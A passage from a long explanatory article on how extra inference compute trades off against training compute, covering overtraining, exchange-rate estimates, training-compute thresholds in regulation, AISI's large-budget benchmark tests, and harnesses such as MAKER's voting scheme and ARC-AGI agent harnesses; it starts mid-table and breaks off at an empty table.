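| 32B, step by step | 79.4% | 66.5% | 74.6% | 12.2 s |

On LogicVista, a set of visual logic puzzles, the 4B model with step-by-step reasoning beats the 32B model's direct answer by 13 points but takes about 30 times as long. If the 32B model also reasons step by step, it beats voting over the 4B model's answers in about a quarter of the time, and it does so on all five benchmarks in the main results. The small model therefore makes sense only for someone who can wait about six seconds but not twelve, or whose hardware can't hold the large one.

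More inference can't replace training on tasks that don't involve reasoning. Neither model gains anything from step-by-step reasoning on RealWorldQA, which mostly tests whether a model can recognize what is in a picture. Sammani and colleagues found that attention to the image is strongest early in an answer and then fades, so a long answer relies increasingly on what the model has already written.

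### Training a small model for many samples

All of these studies examined how to use existing models. A developer who knows in advance that users will draw many samples can also train a different model. The usual rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is that about 20 tokens of text per parameter makes the best use of a training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model. Training a smaller model on more tokens per parameter than this is called overtraining, and companies already do it to make their products cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on about 290 tokens per parameter.

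Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how far to take this if the goal is coverage. They extended the standard formula for a model's loss, a measure of prediction error, with a term for the number of samples k:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here E, A, B, G and the exponents are all fitted constants, so G is not a number of tokens. The developer minimises the loss with 6ND fixed by the training budget and 2Nk fixed by the inference budget, so a smaller model can be trained on more text and sampled more times.

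Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 small models and found that the best model was far smaller than the Chinchilla rule suggests. They trained 21 overtrained models to check this. The table compares the coverage of the best overtrained model with that of the best conventional model at equal training and inference compute.

| Task | Overtrained model | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|
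| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37M parameters) | 27.3% (455M) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.2% (37M) | 0.2% (611M) |

The overtrained models did best on all eight tasks, and also after fine-tuning on the three tasks with suitable training data. But the inference budget allows a 37M model about 27 tries and a 901M model only one, and the scores assume a perfect verifier for the small model's answers. A majority vote might give a very different result. The 901M models, used for comparison on five of the eight tasks, are also a weak baseline because at this training budget they saw only about 5 tokens per parameter. The LAMBADA comparison is fairer, since its 455M baseline saw about 20 tokens per parameter.

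Every model here has fewer than a billion parameters, and some of the scores are close to zero. The reasoning should still apply to larger models wherever a good verifier exists, though the best amount of overtraining could be quite different. The two models in each row had the same training compute, so the result concerns how to divide that compute and doesn't show that inference compute can replace training compute.

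### Estimates of the exchange rate

The earliest careful measurement of this trade-off is in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned with AlphaZero, a method that combines a network's predictions with a search through possible moves. Jones then varied the search during play from 1 to 512 positions per move.

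On the largest board, every tenfold increase in training compute allowed about 15 times less search for the same playing strength, until the search was down to a single position. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training to improve play, and was surprised that the amounts were so close. Jones's explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position.

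A factor of 15 is about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Hex is an easy case for search because the rules are exact and the program can always determine who has won. A language model searching for a proof usually has a much less reliable way to check whether it has succeeded.

Villalobos and Atkinson studied five techniques, including resampling, tree search and chain of thought. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of training compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of extra inference compute, or the reverse. For AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote many programs and filtered them with tests, using 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute saved one order of magnitude of training compute.

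They thought that combining techniques could save two or three orders of magnitude of training compute, but rarely more, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. Tasks whose answers take little compute to verify, such as formal proofs, are an exception. For these, six orders of magnitude more inference compute could save three orders of magnitude of training compute, which is a worse rate but holds over a much wider range.

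These rates are for a single answer, and the total cost depends on how many answers people need. Suppose a developer cuts training compute by a factor of 10 and needs b times as much inference to keep the same performance. With T for the original training compute and I for the original lifetime inference, the change saves compute only if

T/10 + bI < T + I

which means that

I/T < 0.9/(b − 1)

With Jones's factor of 15, replacing training compute with inference compute saves compute overall only if lifetime inference is below about 6% of training compute. In the example of 300 million users, one year's inference is about ten times the training compute, so the swap would use far more compute than it saves. It could be well worthwhile for someone with only a few important questions.

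### Checking the 1.4 figure

The most recent estimate comes from Ruiloba Portilla, who compared published test results for models with different amounts of training compute. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is the same as Jones's rate for Hex, although Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude.

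The factor of 14 also counts tokens, and each token takes more compute in a larger model. If the developers of the 10²⁵ models split their extra training compute evenly between parameters and text, those models have about 3.2 times as many parameters, and each token takes 3.2 times as much compute. The models with less training would then need only about 4.5 times as much inference compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The factor would be just 1.4 if all the extra training compute went into parameters, and the full 14 if it all went into text.

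The comparison also mixes different models released at different times, because it averages the ten best runs in each band of training compute and token use. Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens and often have more training compute, so some of the benefit credited to training compute may come from better data and methods.

Another problem is that the comparison seems to be between reasoning models and ordinary ones. The token counts appear to be totals for a whole benchmark run, and GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the models with less training would have used about 8,000 tokens per question and the others about 560. If the 10²⁴ models were reasoning models, they caught up partly because their developers had trained them to reason, and giving an ordinary 10²⁴ model 14 times as many tokens would not have had the same effect.

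The table compares the estimates. The middle column shows how many orders of magnitude of extra inference compute are needed to save one order of magnitude of training compute.

| Source | Inference per order of training | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | 1.2 | Hex, up to 512 positions per move |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | somewhat more than 1 | Typical single technique |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 1.5 | AlphaCode, resampling |
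| Villalobos and Atkinson | 2 | Tasks with a cheap verifier |
| Ruiloba Portilla | 1.2 (published as 1.4) | GPQA Diamond, tokens only |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods differ so much and the last figure could easily be several times too high or too low. Replacing the first tenfold increase in training compute plausibly takes roughly ten to thirty times as much inference compute, on tasks where extra inference helps at all.

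Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B isn't affected by differences in release date, since OpenAI released both on the same day. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, its score rose about five times as much as the smaller model's for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model's score rose more.

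Each of these rates comes from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so a small error in one score could change the ratio a lot. The larger model generally gained more on harder benchmarks. Similarly, Snell and colleagues found that extra inference was a poor substitute for a larger model on hard questions. Ruiloba Portilla's data contradict a statement in the paper's conclusion that substitution works best on harder tasks.

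### Do training-compute thresholds still work?

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives an example of how extra inference could undermine the training-compute thresholds in some laws. In the example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

The rate in this example, four orders of magnitude of inference compute for three of training compute, is in line with the estimates above, but it is doubtful that the trade extends that far. Three orders of magnitude is the most that Villalobos and Atkinson expected from any combination of techniques, and for tasks with easily checked answers they thought it would take a million times as much inference compute, not 10,000. A gain of one order of magnitude is much more plausible and would be enough for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to match one at the EU's threshold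 of 10²⁵ FLOP on some tasks.

The compute needed wouldn't prevent someone with only a few tasks from doing this. By Villalobos and Atkinson's figures, training GPT-3 took as much compute as generating a trillion tokens. Generating 10,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would take 100 million tokens, or 0.01% of the training compute. Compute would limit wide use, though. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model.

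The main reply to Ord is that the gains from inference compute level off. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* puts the range over which inference compute can usefully replace training compute at a few orders of magnitude in practice. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among the models released in each half-year, although newer models could usually use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. Ord accepts that there are plateaus, and he also expects the most capable systems to be those with a lot of training compute, since they can use the same inference techniques.

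This reply is weakest for tasks whose answers are easy to check. Ruiloba Portilla's data cover single runs and leave out repeated sampling with a filter, which keeps improving for longer than other methods when correct answers can be recognised. Villalobos and Atkinson name hacking as one task that is easy to check in this way, since an attacker can try each attack and see whether it works. Hacking is also one of the abilities that regulators worry about most.

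Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, goes further than Ord and argues that training compute and capability no longer reliably correlate. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, well below the EU threshold. But o1 also writes long chains of thought, so the example doesn't show extra inference making up for less training. It may only show that DeepSeek trained its model efficiently, which is a different problem for thresholds. Caparelli Piochi also says that small models can beat ones 14 times larger, but leaves out the condition that the questions be fairly easy or the model lightly used.

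The cost of extra inference is also falling. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI's reply to Ord, argues that the price of reaching any given level of capability drops quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on one broad index falls by a factor of about 73 a year, though such estimates vary widely. A method that is too expensive for most people today may soon be affordable.

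Developers can also use extra inference to make training data. They let a model work on each problem for a long time, train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. It reached an Elo rating (higher is stronger) of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, so it played at a professional level even without looking any moves ahead. Nobody has publicly shown a similar improvement with a language model. Ord notes that the EU counts this inference as training compute, but its rules apply only once the model is on the market, so a company could use a much stronger model internally without anyone outside knowing.

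Ord suggests adjusting the rules by adding a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models trained to use a lot of inference, or by basing the rules on capability tested with a large inference budget. The EU could adopt capability-based rules under its existing law, but California could not. Caparelli Piochi wants developers to declare the largest reasoning budget they offer and to run safety tests at that budget.

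A simpler fix is to lower the threshold to leave a margin. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If extra inference can make up for one order of magnitude of training compute, some models just under that limit could match models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that use an ordinary amount of inference, at least on some tasks. The limit would then have to be about 10²³ FLOP to keep models below the capability level the ban was meant to prevent.

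## Does extra compute narrow or widen the gap between models?

An older model with a large token budget can match a newer one with a small budget. When both get the large budget, the newer model usually keeps its lead, and that lead tends to grow on long tasks such as breaking into a test network. The best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which in 2026 gave leading models far larger budgets than most benchmarks allow and recorded how their scores rose as they used more tokens.

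### What AISI tested

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers also used AISI's earlier results on two sets of hacking tasks, which brought the total to 12 models. One set has 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model exploits a weakness in a system to find hidden text. The other is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

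On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. An attempt ended when the model ran out of tokens, kept submitting the same answer, or received feedback that an answer was right.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and AISI's limit. For the hacking tasks, the limits were 50 million tokens per capture-the-flag task and 100 million for The Last Ones.

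| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

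The two large gains are averages over models that differed a lot, and the published margin on each is nearly as large as the gain. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so its gain of 11.7 points amounts to less than one and a half problems.

The small gains on the two programming benchmarks aren't surprising, because the usual budgets were already large and AISI less than doubled them. HealthBench is more informative. Models got 625 times the usual budget there and hardly improved, probably because they had no way to check their medical advice.

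On TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, every model was still improving at the budget limit. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most of the others. This is only weak evidence that newer models make better use of long runs, because with 12 problems and five attempts at each, a single success in the second half of the budget makes a curve count as still rising.

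AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from July 2026, reports a larger gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when going from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The gain is larger mainly because the post starts from fewer tokens. The paper measured gains from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, when the models had already solved most of the tasks they were going to solve.

The starting point can't explain the post's gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam. The post starts at 1 million tokens on that test and the paper at 64,000, so the post should show the smaller gain. The post may be giving relative increases, though it doesn't say so. For example, a rise from 34% to 41.5% is 7.5 percentage points, or a relative increase of 22%. The post also covers newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder.

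### Retries, feedback and fresh starts

On Humanity's Last Exam, retries raised the success rate by 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points without this feedback. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback made no statistically clear difference on the other three benchmarks.

Even the 9 points are more than a user would get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

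On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the first three or four submissions gave 90% of the total gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, it took 12 or 13 submissions to reach 90%.

Splitting the full token budget into ten shorter, independent attempts, instead of using it all on one, raised coverage from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. A tenth of the budget is often too little to finish a programming task. On FrontierMath, ten short attempts beat one long attempt only when the total budget was above about 9 million tokens.

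Splitting the budget across several short attempts was the only method in the study that clearly favoured older models. It helped newer models less on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Newer models benefited less partly because they had fewer failures left to fix. The gap narrowed in coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, so the narrowing helps only users who have a good way to identify the correct attempt.

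### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks the older one couldn't, because it succeeds more often on the same tasks, or because it needs fewer tokens and so finishes within the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, which rules out most lucky successes.
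- Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve a task within its reach.

They then estimated how each one changed with release date on tasks of average difficulty. The table converts their estimates into the difference between the oldest and newest model on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solved task |
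|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Capture the flag | +49 points | +22 points | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. Reach and reliability improved most on the harder problems in FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, but the 75% saving falls to about 60% counting only the capture-the-flag tasks that every model could solve. FrontierMath's figures are again shaky, and some of its problems may have been in the newer models' training data.

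Inference compute can help a weaker model make up for some of these differences but not others. If the older model is only less efficient, a user can give it more tokens. If it is less reliable, a user with a good checker can run it again. Reach is much harder to improve this way, because these models had already had millions of tokens and several attempts at each task. More attempts would solve a few more tasks, but probably not half of a benchmark.

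AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, so an older model might be the better choice for a particular job.

### Does a large budget let an old model catch a new one?

The clearest figures come from AISI's estimates of time horizons on its capture-the-flag tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. The July post compares one recent model with the best models available.

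| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| Ratio | 3 | 3.5 |

With 20 times the tokens, the weaker model reached twice the horizon that the frontier model reached on the small budget, or 250% on the gap-closed measure. If the weaker model's horizon rose steadily between the two budgets, it matched the frontier model's at about 16 million tokens, roughly six times what the frontier model used.

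At equal budgets, the gap between the models grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, though the ratio rose only from 3 to 3.5. The weaker model would need about 400 million tokens to match the frontier model's 14 hours, and only if it kept improving at the same rate.

Epoch AI gives a similar example from mathematics. o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, used about 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort to score about 27% on FrontierMath. GPT-5.2, released eight months later, needed about 5 million at low effort for the same score. The older model therefore used nearly nine times as many tokens to match the newer one, which could still be run at higher effort settings.

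AISI's paper compares how much newer and older models' scores rose for every tenfold increase in tokens, once each model had started solving tasks. It shows the curves of individual models only as graphs. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the newer model had the steeper curve in nearly every pair of models. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, this was true of 12 of 15 pairs. With only six models, chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about 7% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, steepness was almost unrelated to release date.

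Other data also suggest that the widening depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend in steepness across models released in successive half-years, but most of the benchmarks used short-answer questions. Extra tokens seem to help newer models more than older ones mainly on long tasks where the model can use tools and test its work.

A newer model can be worse on a small token budget. In data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, OpenAI's o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 when all three had few tokens. Testing only at that budget would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

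### Time horizons at two budgets

The gap between models depends on the compute budget, so the apparent speed of progress does too. AISI found that the trend in frontier time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

AISI had earlier estimated, using the small budget, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the horizons of two frontier models released a year apart would differ by a factor of about 6. If the trend were 60% steeper, the factor would be about 17. These figures are only illustrative, because the 4.7-month estimate covered a longer period than the new comparison.

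The 60% figure is less certain than it looks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few humans have attempted those. In May, AISI said that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The July post used a statistical model to estimate one, and that model's assumptions matter most for the best AI models.

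In the same post, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six and needed a larger budget only for the last. Extra tokens could barely improve these models' results, so an older model could narrow the gap on this set for that reason alone. These results are also hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of only two hours at 2.5 million tokens, possibly because the two-hour figure comes from a fitted line that the best models exceed.

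Models still performed differently on the task The Last Ones, which none finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, while The Decoder notes that older models such as GPT-4o levelled off early. More tokens don't help a model that gets stuck at an early step of a task like this.

### Is recent progress mostly inference spending?

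If newer models do better mainly because they use more tokens, the gap between generations is partly a difference in inference compute. Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that this was largely the case. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier version of Sonnet it probably started from.

Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through them. From the line, he read off what Sonnet 3.7 would score if it used as few tokens as the older model. He attributed any lead that remained at that token count to better training, and the rest of Sonnet 3.7's lead to longer reasoning.

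| Benchmark | Lead at equal tokens | Added by longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This is good evidence about costs, since users pay for those tokens every time. It doesn't show that the older model could have made the same gains by writing more. On the hardest MATH problems, Sonnet 3.7 used up to 30 times as many tokens, and it had been trained to use them. In the earlier tests, Llama-3.3-70B levelled off below a reasoning model of the same size, which suggests that an ordinary model would have gained much less from the extra tokens. The 82% therefore reflects the combined effect of training and inference. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

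Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) extended the argument to agents. Using a chart from METR, he divided the cost of reaching a model's time horizon by the length of that horizon, which gave an hourly rate he could compare with a human's. At their most economical, models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. They cost far more when pushed to their limits, with o3 reaching $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, so Ord concluded that unsustainable spending was driving part of the progress.

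Ord warned that the chart covered few models and that METR's estimates of OpenAI's prices may have been several times too high. Dividing a model's budget by its horizon also overstates what a typical task costs, because the horizon depends partly on the model's successes at longer tasks, which need bigger budgets.

In February 2026 Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that spending per task can rise because the tasks are larger or because the AI costs more for the same amount of work. Suppose an old model does a task that takes a person one hour for $3, and a new model does a four-hour task for $12. Both cost $3 per hour of human labour. If the new model needs $48 for the four-hour task, the rate has risen to $12 per hour. Only this second kind of increase brings AI closer to costing as much as a person.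 Greenblatt suspected that progress in 2025 was mostly of the first kind, but the charts in his post illustrate the idea with invented data.

AISI's figures allow a rough version of this test. Raising the budget 20-fold lengthened the frontier model's horizon 7-fold and the weaker model's 6-fold. By Greenblatt's definition, most of the extra budget went on longer tasks, while the budget per hour of human work rose about threefold. AISI also found that the minimum number of tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a human. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and part of the gain from raising it comes from letting the model finish.

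The attempts were also cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. For a human engineer paid $120 an hour, $10 covers five minutes of work and $60 covers half an hour. Failed attempts add to the cost, but the models were still far cheaper than people on these tasks.

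Epoch AI agreed with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but disputed that those outputs would stay expensive. It estimated that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In its FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2 cost about a third as much as o4-mini because its answers were shorter, even though its price per token was higher. If prices kept falling tenfold each year, a task that cost $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI added that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models, which often do worse on unfamiliar work.

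Ord is right that the best results at any moment take a lot of inference, and Epoch AI is right that the same results soon get cheaper. The falling price is a reason not to use extra compute on an older model. Even if the older model can match a newer one by using nine times the tokens, the newer one may also be cheaper to run.

### Scores as curves

If the ranking of models can change with the compute budget, a single score is of little use unless the budget is reported with it. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argued that single scores hide trends in both capability and safety. He proposed plotting performance against compute instead, and updating companies' safety frameworks to account for users who spend heavily on compute.

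Published benchmark scores often leave out the limits the model ran under. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for scores on their benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit. Nearly half of the sources didn't state how many submissions the model could make, although retries added as many as 25 points in AISI's own tests.

A curve also allows several comparisons between the same two models. One is the gap between them at a fixed budget. Another is how many times more tokens the weaker model needs for the same score, which is more useful to a buyer. A third is which model gains more from the next tenfold increase in budget, which matters to anyone worried about what a well-funded attacker could do. In AISI's time-horizon example, the models differ by a factor of 3 at the small budget, the weaker one needs about six times the tokens to match the frontier model, and the frontier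 model gains slightly more from the next tenfold increase.

The way researchers draw the curve also affects how much a large budget appears to help. AISI took each of its curves from long runs by noting when the model first succeeded. A model told it had only 1 million tokens might have skipped checks or answered sooner, so the left end of such a curve may understate what a small budget can do, which would exaggerate the benefit of a large one.

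Plotting scores against token budget on hard tasks takes a lot of compute because each curve requires many long runs. On its hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so steady improvement needs exponentially more tokens. AISI hopes to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. Comparing models this way would be risky if older models level off sooner, as they do on FrontierMath.

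Researchers are also extending the approach to problems that have no single right answer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives agents 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended research and programming problems, with five sessions per problem. It scores their solutions as they improve and compares them to calculate Elo ratings at each level of token use. This avoids the ceiling that Mythos Preview hit on AISI's hacking tasks, because a better solution can still raise the rating.

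## Can the software around a model make up for a weaker one?

A model's harness, the software around it, partly determines how much the model gains from a large token budget. A harness can split a task into small pieces, run the model's code and have the model try again when a test fails. In one experiment, this let a small model finish a task far too long for the leading models on their own. But when researchers test several models in several harnesses, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of harness, and stronger models can use good harnesses too.

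### A million steps without an error

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error and almost no chance of completing 10,000. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to complete more than a million steps without an error.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. The best models of the time usually failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution themselves.

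The system, called MAKER, treats every move as a separate job.

1. Give the model a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and ask for the next move and the position it leads to.
2. Discard any reply that is too long or in the wrong format.
3. Keep asking until one answer has k more votes than any other.
4. Start the next move from the winning position, without the rest of the history.

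Suppose each vote is independently right with probability p, and every wrong vote goes to the same rival. If the right answer wins with w votes against it, it must have w + k votes in favour, and any such sequence of votes has probability p^(w + k) × (1 − p)^w. Flipping every vote gives a sequence in which the rival wins, with probability (1 − p)^(w + k) × p^w. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. That ratio is the same for every w, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins. This gives

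success rate per step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The success rate for the whole task is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. With p = 99% and 1,048,575 steps, the task almost never succeeds at k = 2, succeeds about 34% of the time at k = 3, and succeeds about 99% of the time at k = 4.

GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error per thousand short replies, so k = 3 was enough for the system to make every move correctly. Reasoning models were not much more accurate on single moves, and some were so expensive per token that even one flawless call per move would have cost more than GPT-4.1 mini with voting.

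This is the strongest case for substitution, because the gap in scores can disappear even when both models use the method. If both are accurate enough on each step, voting brings both scores close to 100%, and the models differ only in cost. The table, calculated with the same formula, shows what would be needed for a 90% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle. The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1).

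| Accuracy of one call | Lead needed (k) | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |

### What the vote can't supply

If all the wrong samples give the same answer, voting makes a step less likely to succeed when p is below 50%. At p = 40% and k = 3, the step's success rate falls to 23%, and a higher k lowers it further. If the mistakes are spread over several answers, the right answer can still win with p below 50%, as in plain majority voting. But a single step where the right answer isn't the most common one will probably make the whole run fail.

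Votes on the same step were also not fully independent. One step took 18 rounds of voting. When the software tried to repair badly formatted replies, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding those replies instead removed many of these double errors.

The other condition is that someone must already know how to break up the task. Here, every prompt contained the strategy, and a short ordinary program could solve the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can find one. Weaker models often have trouble finding the plan.

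The pieces also have to be small. At 99% accuracy per move, giving each call 1,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as giving it one, because the model would almost never get all 1,000 right.

### Puzzles that come with their own tests

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles, each showing about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) built two harnesses around DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, with its reasoning mode switched off.

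In the simpler harness, five model calls describe patterns in the examples. Five more calls each use these descriptions to write a program for the rule. The harness runs the programs on the examples, ranks them by how many examples each reproduces, and submits the two best distinct answers. In the other harness, the program-writing calls can also trigger another analysis of the examples when their programs keep failing.

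On 400 public puzzles, DeepSeek scored 15.5% with a direct answer, 30% with step-by-step reasoning, 57.5% with the simpler harness and 67.25% with the other. Each puzzle cost $0.002 with a direct answer, $0.25 with the simpler harness and $0.62 with the other.

Removing a scratchpad tool from the simpler harness lowered the score by 5.75 points. Removing the ability to revise a failed program lowered it by only 0.75 points, which could be noise. The harness selected well among the finished programs, getting about 95% of the score that perfect selection would have given. The examples in each puzzle act as a good verifier, but many real tasks lack such examples.

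The $0.25 would have bought about 60 step-by-step answers, but Moghe and Chin compared the harnesses only with single answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from spending more, and DeepSeek's own reasoning mode might have provided some of it.

They also ran 99 of the puzzles on Qwen3-235B, another open model.

| Method | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15.2% | 17.2% | −2.0 |
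| Step by step | 32.3% | 28.3% | 4.0 |
| Simpler harness | 59.6% | 48.5% | 11.1 |
| Harness with fresh looks | 69.7% | 54.5% | 15.2 |

Either model with a harness easily beats the other without one. The two models score almost the same when they answer directly, but their scores differ more when both use the same harness.

Adding software around the model helped less in ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of video-game-like puzzles in which the player must also discover the goal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the three best open-source entries by the end of June. The third-place harness could propose several actions, score them and act cautiously when the model was unsure, but its best run had these features switched off. The winning team, Tufa Labs, kept its harness simple and found that hand-built tools made the model perform worse. It credited its gains to better base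 models and to letting the model see images of the game. These are competitors' reports, not controlled experiments, and a single best run may partly reflect luck.

### How much comes from the model and how much from the harness?

Several 2026 studies ran each of their models in each of their harnesses. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used 274 office and programming tasks. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Terminal-Bench 2 and a 45-task subset of SWE-bench, among other benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used 642 programming tasks.

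The table splits the variance in scores into a share due to the model, a share due to the harness, and a remainder due to chance and particular pairings of model and harness. The shares come from simple arithmetic on the published figures.

| Benchmark | Models × harnesses | Model | Harness | Pairing and chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
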